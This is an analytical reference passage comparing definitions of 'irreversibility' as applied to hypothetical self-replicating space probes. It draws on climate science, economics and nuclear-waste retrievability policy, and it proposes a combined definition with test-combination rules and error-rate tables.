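The four definitions agree about Voyager 1 but very little else. In the table below, "physical" means the causal reading, under which a launch becomes irreversible once nothing leaving home could reach what was launched. Under the entropy reading and Planck's, the first six cases are all irreversible, so neither reading distinguishes between them. The table gives the reason after any verdict that differs from the expected one.

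| Case | Expected | Physical | Reachability | Option value | Social entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Fixed-purpose probe | Block | Allow: inside the Local Group a signal can always reach it | Block | Block, except where people are certain or cannot learn: they lose nothing by committing | Block, except under a permanent regime: the future was already settled |
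| Recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Allow | Allow | Block if the recall expires early: people will not have learned enough to use it | Block if nobody in power would send the order |
| Waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | Allow: contact counts, whoever has it | As expected | As expected | As expected |
| Many groups launching | Block | Allow: every probe stays within contact | Block, unless every recall is perfect: the groups could then all use them | Block, though a group judging alone may see no loss | Block, unless lasting variety counts as openness |
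| Building the launcher | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block if one group owns it: the owner decides who leaves |
| Not launching | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, except for a galaxy about to pass out of reach: later knowledge will come too late | Allow |

Counting departures from the expected verdicts is a poor way to choose a definition. The physical definition gets the recallable probe right, but it would give the same verdict if the probe's receiver were removed. The departure in the launcher row may count in favour of social entrenchment, because the launcher has a single owner, which is a good reason to revise the expected verdict.

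Two people could agree on every speed, distance and probability and still reach different verdicts because they define "irreversible" differently. Most people who use the word don't say which definition they mean. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) identified 91 scientific papers in which the idea played a substantive role, only about a quarter of which defined it.

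### Five choices behind the word

Anyone who calls an act irreversible has made at least five choices, usually without mentioning them.

One difference between the definitions is what people must be able to restore. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) asks what kind of thing each sense of the word applies to, and the four definitions apply it to different things. The physical definition is about matter and contact with it, reachability is about states of the world, option value is about choices, and social entrenchment is about control. A fixed-purpose probe loose in the Milky Way leaves contact intact but takes away most of the rest, so only the physical definition allows it.

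Economists have the same problem within their own field. *Irreversibility in Economics* (Perrings and Brock, 2009) traces the idea to three literatures. The first concerns the opportunities people give up by making an irreversible investment, and is the source of the option-value definition. The second concerns lock-in. The third concerns systems with several stable states, which often show hysteresis, meaning that conditions must be pushed back past the point where a change happened in order to undo it. Suppose a lake turns murky when pollution passes 100 units a year and clears only when it falls below 50. Economists from the three traditions could give the town council different answers about the lake and all be right. One from the third tradition would say the damage is hard to reverse, and could say how hard. One who studies option value would ask whether the town might learn something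 that made it want the clear lake back, and one who studies lock-in would ask whether the town's factories would ever agree to the cut.

The definitions also differ in who must be able to do the restoring. The physical definition counts restoration by anything that could ever leave home. The glossary definitions that Buhr and colleagues quote from the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, count only recovery through natural processes, not human repair. Reachability requires naming the agent, the standard option-value models have one decision-maker, and social entrenchment concerns the people who will hold power. This difference causes most of the trouble in the rows for the waiting probe, the many groups and the launcher, because in each row one party keeps an ability that others lose.

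The time allowed for reversal has to be considered together with the cost allowed. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself did. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than the time scale of interest. Suppose an ice sheet melts over 1,000 years and would need 1,200 to regrow. The loss is probably reversible under the older definition, but irreversible under the newer one for anybody planning for the next century. Buhr and colleagues also report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000. The 38-year recall window for a slow probe to the nearest star is a sizeable fraction of the political horizon but a very small fraction of the ethical one. Reachability with a short deadline and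 option value over a whole period of reflection therefore give different verdicts on the same probe.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) offers the most useful idea about cost. It defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's performance, which depends on how long the effects last, what revoking the act would cost, and whether anything could substitute for what people lost. Revocability is narrower. Once people have settled what would count as a substitute, they can measure how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time.

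The effort needed to revoke a launch therefore changes over time and depends on the probe. When a slow fixed-purpose probe leaves for the nearest star, people can at first revoke the launch by sending one faster ship. Once no ship can overtake the probe, they would have to fight a war over one star system, and later a war over many. For the first 38 years, a radio message is enough to revoke the launch of a recallable probe. But even a launch that people revoke in time may not be fully reversible. If a probe stops after dismantling a moon, whether the system is as good as before depends on whether people wanted raw material, which another moon could supply, or that particular moon.

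The last row of the table depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. That choice also explains the odd result for the permanent regime, since a launch can close very little if the future it is compared with was already closed. One climate study in Buhr and colleagues' review chooses its baseline carefully. It treats a part of the climate as reversible if, after a period of excess warming, it ends up within the normal variation of a world that never had the excess. The study thus compares two courses of events at the same date, allowing for some noise, rather than comparing before and after. For probes, the same test would compare the Galaxy after a recall with the Galaxy as it would have been at that date without a launch.

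Finally, anyone defining irreversibility has to choose whether importance is part of the definition. Doctors call a loss of hearing irreversible because no available treatment restores something their patients need, but they would rarely use the word for a small scar. Buhr and colleagues conclude that in environmental research "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. The physical definition leaves importance out, so it gives the same verdict on a torch beam and an important message. Reachability weights every state equally unless someone supplies other weights. Option value puts the judgement of importance into the payoffs, and social entrenchment puts it into the choice of which features of society to track. None of the four definitions gives usable verdicts without that judgement.

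### How nuclear engineers wrote it down

Engineers who plan to bury nuclear waste have had to make these choices in public. The waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and people living near a proposed site often want to know whether anyone could retrieve it. Between 2007 and 2011, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran a project on this question with 15 countries.

The project's final report, NEA's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), distinguishes reversibility, the ability in principle to change or reverse decisions as a repository develops, from retrievability, the ability in principle to recover the waste once it is underground. Operators of WIPP, a repository in New Mexico, have twice retrieved a package because of concerns about quality assurance, without reversing the decision to bury waste there. At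 Yucca Mountain, a planned repository in Nevada, the decision was hard to reverse even though there was no waste to retrieve. The US Department of Energy tried to withdraw its licence application in 2010, but a licensing board refused because the governing law made no provision for withdrawal.

Even here, usage varies. *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*, by Britain's advisory committee CoRWM, uses "reversibility" to mean removing waste by reversing the original emplacement process, which the NEA would call a form of retrieval.

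French law does more than define reversibility. Under the text adopted in Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016), successive generations must be able either to continue with a repository or to reassess earlier choices. This ability must last at least 100 years, with a review at least every five, and only a new law can authorise final closure. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), counted this among the guarantees that protect later generations' freedom of choice. Under the safety institute's briefing, IRSN's *La réversibilité* (2023), the period of reversibility lasts as long as people can remove the packages with available technology. A shorter brochure, NEA's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011), specifies only that the effort be "reasonable". Together, these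 documents specify who must be able to reverse the decision, for how long, by what means and, loosely, with how much effort.

The NEA also grades retrieval in six stages, the last two of which the table combines. A recallable probe goes through roughly similar ones.

| Waste | How to get it back | Recallable probe | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a store | Take it out, as the design intends | On the launcher | Cut the power |
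| In an open disposal cell | Reverse the emplacement | In flight, inside the recall window | Send the order |
| In a sealed cell | Prepare the site underground first | At its first star, before any copies leave | Send the order and accept damage to one system |
| In a sealed zone | Dig out the galleries again | Spreading | Send the order and wait for it to overtake the edge |
| In a closed repository, or in the distant future | Dig new shafts, or mine the waste like ore | Past the horizon's deadline, or with a broken receiver | An order no longer works |

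Retrieving waste gets harder at each stage but never impossible, and the NEA regards deep burial as reversible in principle even after the containers have rotted. A stop order to the probes takes about as much effort in year 37 as in year 1, but in year 39 it can no longer prevent the arrival, and if the receiver has failed it has no effect. Waste also stays in one place and becomes less radioactive, while probes move away and multiply. A waste regulator can reasonably expect a gradual warning, but a protecting authority that expected one would be unprepared.

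Several of the procedures would also suit probes. The NEA recommends hold points, where officials stop and decide whether to go back, using criteria agreed in advance. For a probe, the obvious hold points are before launch, before the recall window closes and before the first copies leave. The French law requires a pilot phase in which every package stays easy to retrieve and operators practise retrieval. Probe builders could likewise be required to recall test probes within the solar system first. In Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025), a working group of local nuclear-information commissions wants the French reviews, the first of them expected around 2028, to set out which physical features and decisions are fixed and which can still change. An authority could publish a similar list for every launch it permits.

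The NEA's strictest principle is harder to apply to probes. Regulators must license a closed repository as safe without counting on anyone's ability to retrieve the waste, because the society that would retrieve it may no longer exist. By the same reasoning, nobody should launch a recallable probe unless they would accept what it does if the recall fails. That would rule out a probe with doubtful goals, however good its receiver. The rule makes sense for waste because engineers think they know a final state that is safe without supervision. Nobody in the middle of a long reflection knows which goals are safe, so applying the rule strictly would permit little besides modest explorers. Barlow's design would come closest to passing, because its probes stop building more if signals from Earth stop.

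There is also less pressure to launch probes than to dispose of nuclear waste. The waste already exists and has to go somewhere, and leaving it in a surface store burdens the people who guard it, but a launch can wait at very little loss. The NEA's warning that open options burden whoever inherits them still applies, though. Later generations would at the very least have to decide whether to stop the probes, and guarding stop codes and maintaining transmitters for ten thousand years would be a considerable burden.

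### A combined definition

The following definition is this reference's own proposal, though most of its parts come from the work above:

Suppose a community is deciding whether to take an action. The action is irreversible if it makes an important class of outcomes unachievable within a stated time and with the resources the community can spare, when those outcomes would otherwise have stayed achievable.

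Each of the five choices appears in it, and the authority's founders have to fill them in before anyone proposes a launch. For the test, suppose they fill them in as follows:

- The community is everyone taking part in the reflection, acting through institutions they share. A way that needs the consent of somebody free to refuse does not count, but the community's own reluctance closes nothing.
- The stated time is 10,000 years. People must be able to start towards the outcome at any point in that time; the outcome itself may take longer, as anything in Andromeda would.
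- A way is affordable if it costs no more than one year of the community's output and would work at least 99 times in 100.
- "Otherwise" means what would have happened without the act, and the authority assesses related acts together.
- A class of outcomes is important if at least a tenth of the community has put it on a public list in advance. If each person may name one, the list can never hold more than ten.

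All these numbers are placeholders, and the results are:

| Case | Expected | Combined definition |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Allow | Allow: nothing on the list depends on it |
| Fixed-purpose probe | Block | Block: orders reach it, but defeating it costs too much |
| Recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Allow if it spreads slowly, block if it spreads fast |
| Waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | Allow if shared institutions control the transmitter, otherwise block |
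| Many groups launching | Block | Block, unless a common body can recall all the probes |
| Building the launcher | Allow | Allow if shared, block if the owner can keep others from leaving |
| Not launching | Allow | Allow: the galaxies would pass out of reach anyway |

In the recallable case, the definition gives a more exact answer than the expected verdict did. Suppose people decide only at the end of the 10,000 years to send the stop order. If long stops for copying keep the probes' average speed just under 1% of light speed, the order catches them about 92 years later. By then they have settled a region of some 13,000 stars, around one in ten million of those in the Galaxy. Hardly any class of outcomes would depend on so few stars. If the probes spread at half light speed, the order takes another 10,000 years to catch them, and by then they have settled a region 10,000 light years in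 radius, containing billions of stars. The recall works equally well in both cases, but only the slow launch leaves most of the Galaxy open.

The rule about reluctance is there because two cases need opposite treatment. If rival groups can each refuse to recall their probes, their refusal has to count as an obstacle, or the authority would accept a recall system that works perfectly but goes unused. But if a whole society reveres a constitution that it could repeal tomorrow, counting its reluctance would imply that a fixed-purpose launch closed off nothing, and the authority would allow the launch. The rule gives the expected verdict in both cases. It doesn't help where rulers whom nobody can outvote have already closed off the future, because the launch then removes few options that were still open. Such a society has no deliberating community left for the definition to protect, and probably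 no working authority either.

### Where it still fails

Probes that wait are the hardest case. If a tenth of the community lists "most stars remain untouched", a fleet that takes control of the Galaxy and waits removes a listed outcome for as long as the machines are in place, unless people can easily order them to withdraw and leave the systems as they found them. If only a twentieth lists it, the same fleet is allowed to launch. The verdict therefore depends on how many people list the outcome, even when the probes are identical.

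More fundamentally, the definition treats the deliberating community as fixed, although a waiting fleet could change it by giving factions a reason to seize the transmitter and end the debate early. At launch, every listed outcome might still be open and every procedure fair, but the fleet could still do damage through its effect on the deliberation, which the definition does not measure.

The combined definition gives the expected verdict that not launching is not irreversible, but partly by luck. When the authority vetoes a launch to a galaxy at the edge of reach, the veto is also an act, because without it the probe would have left and the galaxy would have stayed available. The veto removes every way of using that galaxy. The only reason the definition does not classify the veto as irreversible is that one galaxy in 20 billion is not an important class. The same reasoning applies each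 time a community renews a wait. A community that renewed a 10,000-year wait 100,000 times would have waited a billion years and lost well over a tenth of the reachable galaxies, without any single renewal counting as irreversible. Assessing the renewals together would catch this, but someone would have to decide in the first century that they belonged together.

A definition can miss small launches in the same way. A fixed-purpose probe with a dependable generation limit, aimed at one remote galaxy, leaves almost every other option open. A thousand groups could each send one without any single launch counting as irreversible.

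The judgement of importance may be the weakest part. With a threshold of a tenth of the population, none of the hundred rival groups, each with 1%, could protect its own hopes for the stars without allies. With a threshold of 1%, each group could put an outcome on the list, so a single group could stop almost any large project. Choosing the threshold is a political bargain, and factions that expect to be small will want a different one from those that expect to be large. People born later, and any beings already living at the destination, have no vote on the list. A founding generation could arrange for the list to be reopened every century. That would help people born later, but they might find that an earlier launch had already ruled out an outcome nobody had thought to list.

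Still, people at least argue about importance openly, and before they are considering a particular launch. Under the older definitions, they would argue about it through the choice of a discount rate or a set of payoffs, where few people would notice.

### Several tests at once

The authority could instead keep the separate definitions and combine their verdicts. It might block any act that is irreversible under at least one definition, or only acts that are irreversible under all of them.

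Requiring a launch to meet all four definitions before it counts as irreversible doesn't work. The physical definition never counts a fixed-purpose probe that stays in the Local Group, so one such probe could take over the whole Milky Way with the authority's permission. Dropping the physical definition helps, but the option-value definition would still not count a launch by a society certain of its values, and the entrenchment definition would not count one by a permanent regime, even though these are the launchers the authority has most reason to fear.

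Letting any one test block an act has the opposite fault. If the entropy reading is among the tests, the authority can ban even ordinary acts such as eating lunch. Even without it, whenever a galaxy is about to pass out of reach, the option-value test blocks waiting and the other tests block sending a fixed-purpose probe there, so the authority would have to condemn both choices.

Hypothetical error rates illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the authority uses the three tests other than the physical one, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless acts and misses 10% of dangerous ones, with independent errors.

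| Rule | Harmless acts blocked | Dangerous acts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test blocks | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 27% |

If a single missed probe could take over a galaxy, a rule that allows 2.8% of dangerous launches is far too lax, and one that allows 27% is absurd. These figures also assume that the tests fail independently, which is optimistic. All three tests rely on the same engineers' estimate of whether the recall works, so if that estimate is wrong, they will probably fail together, and the "any one" rule would allow well over 0.1% of dangerous launches.

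The combined definition is closer to the "all" rule than it appears, because an act must meet every condition to count as irreversible. It must close off outcomes, those outcomes must be important, and every way back must be too expensive or too unreliable. Each condition exempts more acts, which helps keep the authority's powers narrow but makes the definition poor at catching dangers nobody foresaw.

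As a reasonable compromise, an objection under any of the three tests could trigger a hold of, say, ten years, while inspectors examine the probe and its builders practise the recall. Only the combined definition could justify a longer ban. A ten-year hold puts about 30 galaxies out of reach, which is a tiny loss for the chance to re-examine something that might take over the Milky Way. To stop officials from turning repeated holds into a ban, the founders could allow only one per launch unless the builders changed the design.
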